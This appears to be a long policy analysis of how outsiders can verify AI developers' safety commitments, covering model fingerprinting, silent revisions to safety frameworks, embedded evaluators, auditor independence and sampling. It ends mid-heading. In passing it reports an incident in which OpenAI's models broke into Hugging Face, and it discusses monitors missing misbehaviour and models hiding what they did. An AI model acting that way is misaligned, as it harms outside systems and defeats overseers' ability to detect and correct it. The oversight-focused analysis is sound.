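A developer can follow its testing schedule and still serve customers a different version from the one tested, by mistake or to save money. The *file fingerprints* in the register of models, which don't reveal the weights, offer a first check. The evaluator computes a fingerprint of the weights during the test. An auditor later computes one from the file on the machines that serve customers, and the two should match.

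Even a harmless change, such as storing the same weights in another format, alters the fingerprint, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach. A match doesn't prove much by itself either, because the machine might be running another file, or the same weights with different instructions. The evaluator should fingerprint the instructions, filters and list of tools separately, so that the auditor can see which part has changed.

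*Signed hardware reports* can connect the file to what the machine is running. Chan suggests using them to let outsiders verify that a system's instructions match the published ones, though this might slow the service. Even if the chips were secure, the auditor would need a way to link customers' requests to the machines that answered them.

An outsider with no access to the machines can make a *statistical comparison of outputs*. On the day of the test, the evaluator asks the model the same questions many times and saves the answers. Later, someone asks the public service those questions and checks whether the answers follow the same pattern. Comparing single answers wouldn't work because a model's replies usually vary randomly.

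Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and a substitute does so 60% of the time. With about 360 answers from each, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the service sends only one request in ten to the substitute, its overall rate is 69%, and the auditor needs about 33,000 answers each from the tested model and the service to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Using many different questions can reduce the number of answers needed, especially if the two models differ sharply on some of them.

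False alarms add up too. An auditor who checked twelve systems every month at the 5% level would get about seven false alarms a year even if the developer never changed anything. A stricter level would produce fewer but require more answers.

The developer could defeat the comparison by recognising the auditor's questions and sending them to the tested model. The auditor should therefore use ordinary customer accounts and vary the questions, which requires saving the tested model's answers to many questions during the original test. Even then, a substitute model that behaves differently only in response to a rare phrase would probably pass. The auditor would need access to the weights or the machines to rule that out.

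## Reporting changes and detecting a rewritten commitment

An auditor can confirm that customers get the tested model and still miss that the developer has rewritten its promise. Suppose a developer promises to devote at least 20% of its chip-hours to safety research every quarter. A year later, it starts counting misuse filters as safety research. The next year it replaces the quarterly figure with an annual one, and the year after that it changes "will devote" to "aims to devote". An auditor who then reads only the current text can truthfully report that the developer is keeping its commitment, even if the research that the original promise covered has fallen to 9% of chip-hours.

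Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this rewriting a reader could discover from what developers publish about their own revisions.

### How much change developers leave out

Twelve developers have safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of each framework, along with the developer's account of its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across their twelve revisions, matching each commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one and noting any that were new.

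A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the responsible party, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence of a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section isn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two forms:

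strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = changes not mentioned ÷ all material changes

Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader can tell from this that the interval changed, but not that it became longer, so the change counts as silent under the strict rate but not under the lenient one.

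xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
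| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Long explanations didn't identify many more of the changes than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long but leaves two thirds of the changes unidentified. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 has the lowest strict rate. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of this.

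A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works best. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, and Zhu left these out of the 64% because a redline shows every change by definition. Zhu tested this on the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1, which marked all five material changes. Anthropic didn't identify two of them in its written summaries. Zhu classified four of the five changes as weakenings, while Anthropic (2026) described the main edits on its version-history page as minor updates that didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

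Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes, so the 75% doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the rates were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention the subject of a changed commitment about as often in both cases, but are less likely to make clear that it got weaker than that it got stronger.

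The study's main limitation is that Zhu was the only human coder. The other coders were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. Two Claude models checked a sample, and their agreement with Zhu about whether accounts had identified the changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially fragile, since it fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but it is 49% when changes are counted by section of the document instead of by commitment.

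Leaving a change out of a changelog isn't evidence of intent either, because the writers may simply have described the themes they had in mind. The 64% figure is rough, but even if it were 49%, an auditor couldn't rely on developers' accounts and would have to compare the texts.

### Two rewritten promises

Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it had been used, or could be used, to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model reaches it only if people have used the model to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

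The revision removed the fixed period for comparison as well as the 2x figure, which was only an example. If the rate of progress doubled between 2024 and 2026, the company could treat those faster years as part of the historical rate and require a further acceleration from there. The threshold also no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet been used to do so. An auditor with only version 3.0 would have no number or starting period to test against.

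Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, was much larger. Under version 2.2, the company would pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place. It now says it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also moved a future security standard, designed to stop states from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

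Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would bring expensive protections or a pause.

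Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund point out that the warning was in a footnote.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before acting against the old policy, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made its future promises harder to trust. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to think that an honest revision was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

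Anthropic discussed the pause at length, but its reasons for that change don't explain why its account omitted so much else. According to Zhu, the company never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also didn't tell readers that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. A company with a good reason for weakening one promise can still list the others it changed.

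### What California and the EU require

Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't define "material", and it doesn't require the developer to compare the new text with the old one or keep the old one online. Because the 30 days start when the framework is modified, the public may not learn that a commitment was removed until a month later.

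The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, among other reasons. It must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It is less clear whether the ban covers a misleading statement about what a revision changed.

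Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer that updates its framework must include a changelog describing "how and why" it changed the framework, with a version number and date. The developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. It must also assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must include any instances in which the developer didn't follow the framework, and why.

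Reports on individual models need a changelog too. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the five-day deadline also applies to updates to these reports, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report first. The public gets only summarised versions of frameworks and model reports, and only "as necessary". The EU regulator can therefore compare complete texts, but the public may not be able to. In California, the public can read the new text, apart from redactions, but has to find the changes itself.

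Neither rule necessarily covers a developer's best-known promises. Anthropic could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without having to publish a justification under California law, because its compliance framework is separate from that policy. The compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions. But Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer available on the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

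### A justification and a list of changes

Suppose a developer revises its spending floor and publishes this justification: "Monitoring has become central to keeping advanced models safe, and our commitment now reflects that." The statement may be true and would probably satisfy California's rule, but readers would learn much more from a list of the changes.

| Old text | New text | What it alters | Direction |
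|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the published list of safety topics | The same research, plus monitoring of deployed systems | Scope | Weaker |
| In each calendar quarter | In each calendar year | Threshold | Weaker |
| Our finance team checks the figure | An outside auditor checks the figure | Responsible party | Stronger |

The justification gives a reason for the first change and doesn't mention the other two.

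The EU's changelog comes closer to such a list, but a developer can describe "how" it changed a framework in very general terms. In June 2026, Anthropic recorded in the changelog of its compliance framework that it had revised a threshold for automated research "to better reflect the underlying threat model". Readers can't tell from this entry whether the threshold went up or down.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This should take little work, since a computer can mark the edits and the people who drafted them know what they meant to change. A regulator could also check the list for omissions without access to confidential data.

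The main difficulty is that the developer decides which changes are material. Anthropic and Zhu evidently disagreed about version 3.1. A redline guards against omissions, and Zhu suggests that publishing one would be enough to meet the duty. But a redline doesn't give the direction of a change, which Zhu's own proposal requires, and Anthropic didn't give the direction anywhere for two of the five changes in version 3.1. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, would also mark almost the whole document as new. Developers should publish both a redline and a list of changes, so that readers can use the redline to find edits missing from the list.

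A duty to list changes could also encourage vaguer promises, because a developer that has promised only "appropriate" testing can test much less without changing the promise's wording. The duty works best for commitments that already contain numbers, dates and named people.

### Leaving room for revision

Developers sometimes have good reason to change a commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving the methods. It also reported that its techniques couldn't confidently establish a safety margin that the policy called for. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also lets a dangerous change go unnoticed for longer.

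*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. It concludes that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and reasons for each change. Four safeguards would help while still letting developers correct mistakes.

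A *notice period* lets outsiders object before a change takes effect. Sixty days would probably give an auditor enough time to compare the old and new texts and recalculate recent figures. Changes that only strengthen a commitment could take effect at once.

Marked-up versions are useful only if the old versions remain available. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words, which left its framework covering only models that exceeded the frontier, not those that matched it. Developers should keep every version at a permanent address and publish a fingerprint of each file. Anthropic already preserves old goals from its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording, target date and outcome of a safeguard-testing goal that the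 company completed in October.

The old terms should remain binding until a stated date, and a revision should never excuse an earlier breach. Anthropic's evaluations were three days late under the rule then in force, even though the new rule would have allowed the delay. A developer should change its definition of spending only at the start of a reporting period, and should announce the change beforehand. Otherwise it could wait for the quarter's figures and then choose the definition under which it passes.

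Outside approval is worth requiring for revisions that weaken a commitment. A revision that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another should count as a weakening, as it does in Zhu's study. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. A developer could let a similar body veto revisions that weaken its policy.

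A veto might keep a mistaken promise in force, so the approving body should decide by a deadline, perhaps within 30 days, and publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the old terms should continue to apply. In an emergency, it could approve a temporary suspension that ends automatically.

The stronger objection is that developers will promise less if they can't easily weaken their promises later. One answer is to require approval only for weakening any of a short list of binding commitments, and let the developer revise its other goals freely. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by separating its commitments from its roadmap goals. But moving a promise from the binding list to the goals would have to count as a weakening.

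### A specimen report

A periodic report should put changes to the commitments next to the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section near the front on changes to its policy since the previous report, including two revised thresholds. The sample report below does this for an invented developer and covers July to September 2027. The developer has promised a minimum level of spending and a capability threshold, and it wants to start counting tests of dangerous capabilities as safety research.

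| Field | Spending floor | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact commitment | "We will devote at least 20% of our chip-hours each quarter to research on the published list of safety topics." | "We will use a model for AI research only if we can show with 95% confidence that it scores below 150 on the named index." |
| Version | 1.0, in force since 1 October 2026 | 1.0, in force since 1 October 2026 |
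| Models covered | All 14 in the register; 2 added and 1 retired since June | The 9 that worked on AI research |
| Method | Job log, adjusted for chip speed | Index version 5, with filters off; last full test on 12 August |
| Result | 151.2 million of 800 million chip-hours, or 18.9% | Highest score 145.1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 percentage points either way | Standard error 1.5, giving an upper limit of 147.6 |
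| Outcome under the terms in force | Missed | Met |
| Explanation | Total compute grew by 25% since the last quarter, but safety research by only 18% | None needed |
| Changes that could affect the result | None | No change since the test that requires a new one |
| Changes to the commitment | From 1 October, tests of dangerous capabilities count as safety research (weaker); the floor rises to 23% (stronger) | None |
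| Reason for the changes | Staff could not consistently separate these tests from other safety research | None needed |
| Notice and approval | Announced 1 August; outside body approved it on 28 August, on condition that the floor rose | None needed |
| Restated past figures | See the next table | None, because the index version is the same |
| Outside check | Auditor's name, the records it saw and any disagreement | Testers' name, their access and any disagreement |
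| Person responsible | Name and signature | Name and signature |

The old definition applied until the end of September, so the developer missed its spending floor. The new definition can't remove that breach, whatever penalty follows. The restated figures show how much difference the definition makes.

| Quarter | Safety share, old definition | Safety share, new definition |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
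| January to March 2027 | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| April to June 2027 | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| July to September 2027 | 18.9% | 23.2% |

In the first three quarters, the new definition added an average of 3.1 percentage points, so the approving body raised the floor from 20% to 23%. This conversion is imperfect because testing grew so quickly in the latest quarter that the developer would have met the new floor while missing the old one. The developer should therefore publish both series for at least another year. If its next report gave only a new figure of 23.5% beside the old 18.9%, readers would think safety research had grown substantially, although nearly all of the increase would come from the new definition.

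If the index changed, the developer would need to restate the capability threshold and its models' scores in the same way.

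## Who checks, what they can see and how independent they are

The specimen report has a row for an outside check. How much readers can rely on that check depends on what the checker could see and whether the developer could have kept unfavorable findings out of the report.

### Four levels of access

Some outsiders see only what a developer publishes. Others also get answers and data on request, work inside the company much as an employee does, or inspect its compute records directly. The table shows what outsiders with each level of access can determine about the specimen's two promises: a safety share of at least 20% and a score below 150 for any model used in AI research.

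| Access | Spending floor | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer has reported a figure, and what it counted | Whether it has reported a score, and for which version |
| Answers and data on request | Whether the figure follows from the records supplied | Whether the results supplied support the conclusion |
| Employee-like access | Whether work labelled as safety research really is, and whether safety teams get their chips | Whether the testing was good enough, and which unreleased models exist |
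| Compute records | The share of chip-hours under each label, if the records are complete | Which models did AI research, but not how capable they are |

Compute records alone are not enough to verify either promise. Someone with the job log can add up the chip-hours, but often has to ask researchers what an experiment was for. An evaluator inside the company can ask them, but could work alongside the safety team for months without hearing about a data centre that the company rents elsewhere.

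Checking the data a developer supplies on request is useful mainly when the developer is honest. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. But a reviewer can't easily tell what else the developer has. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research noticed gaps in the data when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit; a less careful team might have finished without it.

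### What public documents could settle about the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues used only public documents in their study of the 2023 White House commitments. They scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on each of 30 indicators, based on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

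Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. They didn't use leaks or press reports, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well also has a reason not to describe how. OpenAI got no credit for a programme to detect insider threats, but it may have had one that it didn't disclose.

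High scores need the same caution. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and audio, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. Since the researchers used only the companies' own documents, a company could also earn a point for a description that was more flattering than accurate.

A review of public documents can show that a company hasn't reported taking an action, but rarely that it hasn't taken it. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. If a company had committed to spending a minimum amount, the report would at least give an auditor a figure to check.

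### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 relies on checkers with more access. It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
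2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House announced one (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord. Because of that wording, a company whose committee first meets after that date may not have broken any promise.

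According to National Law Review, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, which methods to use, what to report or whether to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

An auditor could do everything the accord calls for without checking either promise in the specimen report. The four layers set no minimum spending level or capability threshold, and the auditor only assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". If a developer designs a monitor to review one session in a hundred and it does so, it is operating as intended, however much it misses. The minimum standards due in January could fix this, but the companies may write them loosely.

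### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, nearly employee-level access to a developer's staff and systems. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that month.

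By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed agreements, on very different terms. The table compares three of these agreements. The details for OpenAI come from the evaluators' own announcements, and those for Anthropic come from its October announcement, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
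|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI pre-approves the employees it may talk to freely | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
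| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | The same, and no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic also has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

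OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing because, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer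 assessment with broader access for early 2027.

For standing commitments, there is a bigger gap in what the assessors will examine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. The projects should still reveal a lot about how OpenAI's models behave. But if OpenAI had promised a safety share of 20%, none of these assessors would be responsible for checking whether it had kept the promise. OpenAI's list of resources for them includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention a complete job log or chip contracts.

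### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Yet it will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. The two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Accenture therefore doesn't seem to meet Anthropic's own condition. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture also wouldn't meet.

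The nonprofits avoid this problem by raising money elsewhere. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donations may not be enough to support a whole industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

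Donors and staff can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation that Transluce will use to document its pilot. He objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating a job with the developer they are assessing. A fixed cooling-off period before evaluators can take such jobs would help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols.

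A developer's power to choose its auditor may matter more than the fee it pays. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in writing, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

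Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks don't choose their supervisors, but OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of its team. Developers could come closer to the banking model by paying into a common fund and letting another body assign auditors for fixed multi-year terms. A developer could still object to an individual on security grounds, but couldn't drop an auditor for writing a critical report.

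### Who may edit or delay the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

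Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two days after Reuters published its report, Anthropic announced terms for METR that rule out a veto.

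Even narrow redactions can remove the most important finding about a spending commitment. Anthropic named compute and training information as commercially sensitive when explaining why it can't publish everything about its safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If a developer can redact compute figures, an evaluator that finds safety research received 12% of chip-hours instead of the promised 20% may be able to publish only that it disagrees with a redaction. The commitment should therefore specify in advance that the developer can't redact whether it met the floor, by how much it exceeded or missed it, or how certain the evaluator is.

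Under its terms, Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so if it found that one had passed a capability threshold, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

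An evaluator's right to explain the limits on what it could see is valuable because it lets readers tell whether the evaluator looked and found nothing or couldn't look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers still can't judge the missing evidence, however. In METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

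A developer can also benefit from delaying an evaluator's report. If it can review the report for as long as it likes, a finding about one model may not be published until the next has replaced it. An agreement should give the developer a fixed period to request redactions, perhaps ten business days, after which the evaluator may publish. If the report describes unfixed security flaws, only the passages describing them should be held back longer.

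### Whether staff can speak freely

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

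OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

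Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described what the researchers did. But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had good grounds. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably avoid talking to evaluators.

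Employees' freedom to talk to evaluators matters a great deal for checking a spending floor. A job log may show 5 million chip-hours under "safety", but the researchers who worked on a capability project are the people most likely to know that a manager relabelled it in the last week of the quarter. OpenAI has a policy that bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to report to government agencies. That right doesn't cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee couldn't report a mislabelled project to Apollo without OpenAI's involvement.

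Anthropic's terms are better on this point because they let employees share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in a few restricted categories. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could go further by giving employees a written list of what they may not tell an evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone for sharing anything else. That would protect real secrets and make clear to employees what they can share.

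### Keeping up with a fleet that changes every month

METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. A delay like this does little harm when checking a spending floor, because the chip-hours a developer used last quarter don't change. It is a serious problem when checking a capability threshold, because a developer that updates its models monthly will have replaced the assessed version twice within nine weeks.

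There are also few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A small team can still do well on a narrow question. In three weeks, one person from METR and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

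*Sampling* lets a small team check many systems, as it does with chip-hours. In the earlier example of a developer with twelve systems, the testing plan that took less work involved 45 full tests a year, each taking 100 person-days. Six evaluators who each work 220 days a year could repeat 13 of them if they did nothing else. If nine of the 45 tests were badly flawed and the evaluators chose their 13 at random after the developer had filed its results, there is a 97% chance that they would repeat at least one flawed test. If only two were flawed, the chance is about 50%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread careless testing, but it could easily miss a flaw in a single important test. Evaluators should always repeat the tests of systems close to a threshold and sample the rest.

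*Continuous access* helps evaluators notice changes between tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. But an evaluator whose six-week pilot ends in January can't tell whether a model that finishes training in February followed the same procedures. If access lasts for years, evaluators may come to see problems the way their hosts do. Rotating some of the team each year would reduce that risk while keeping some people who know the systems.

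*AI-assisted review* is the only practical way to read everything, but it isn't yet reliable enough to use on its own. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

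When people spot-check the agents' work, they can easily miss the misbehaviour that the agents missed. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 show serious misbehaviour. It flags 80 of those and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones, so people have about 1,080 flagged transcripts to read. The other 20 bad transcripts are among the roughly 98,900 that the agent cleared. If people read 300 of the cleared transcripts at random, they have about a 6% chance of finding any of the 20.

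Evaluators can test an AI agent that reviews transcripts by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among them. If the agent catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases like them is probably between 67% and 89%, and the evaluators can report that range with their findings. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, including attempts by a model to hide what it did. Where they can, the evaluators should also use a reviewing model from a different developer, because one from the same developer may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

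## Enforcement: what happens when a commitment is broken

An evaluator who discovers a broken promise usually cannot punish anyone. The fictional developer in the specimen report promised 20% of its chip-hours to safety research but gave 18.9%. The consequences for the developer depend largely on whether it made that promise in a blog post, a customer contract, a share prospectus or a safety framework published under California law.

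### Five sources of force

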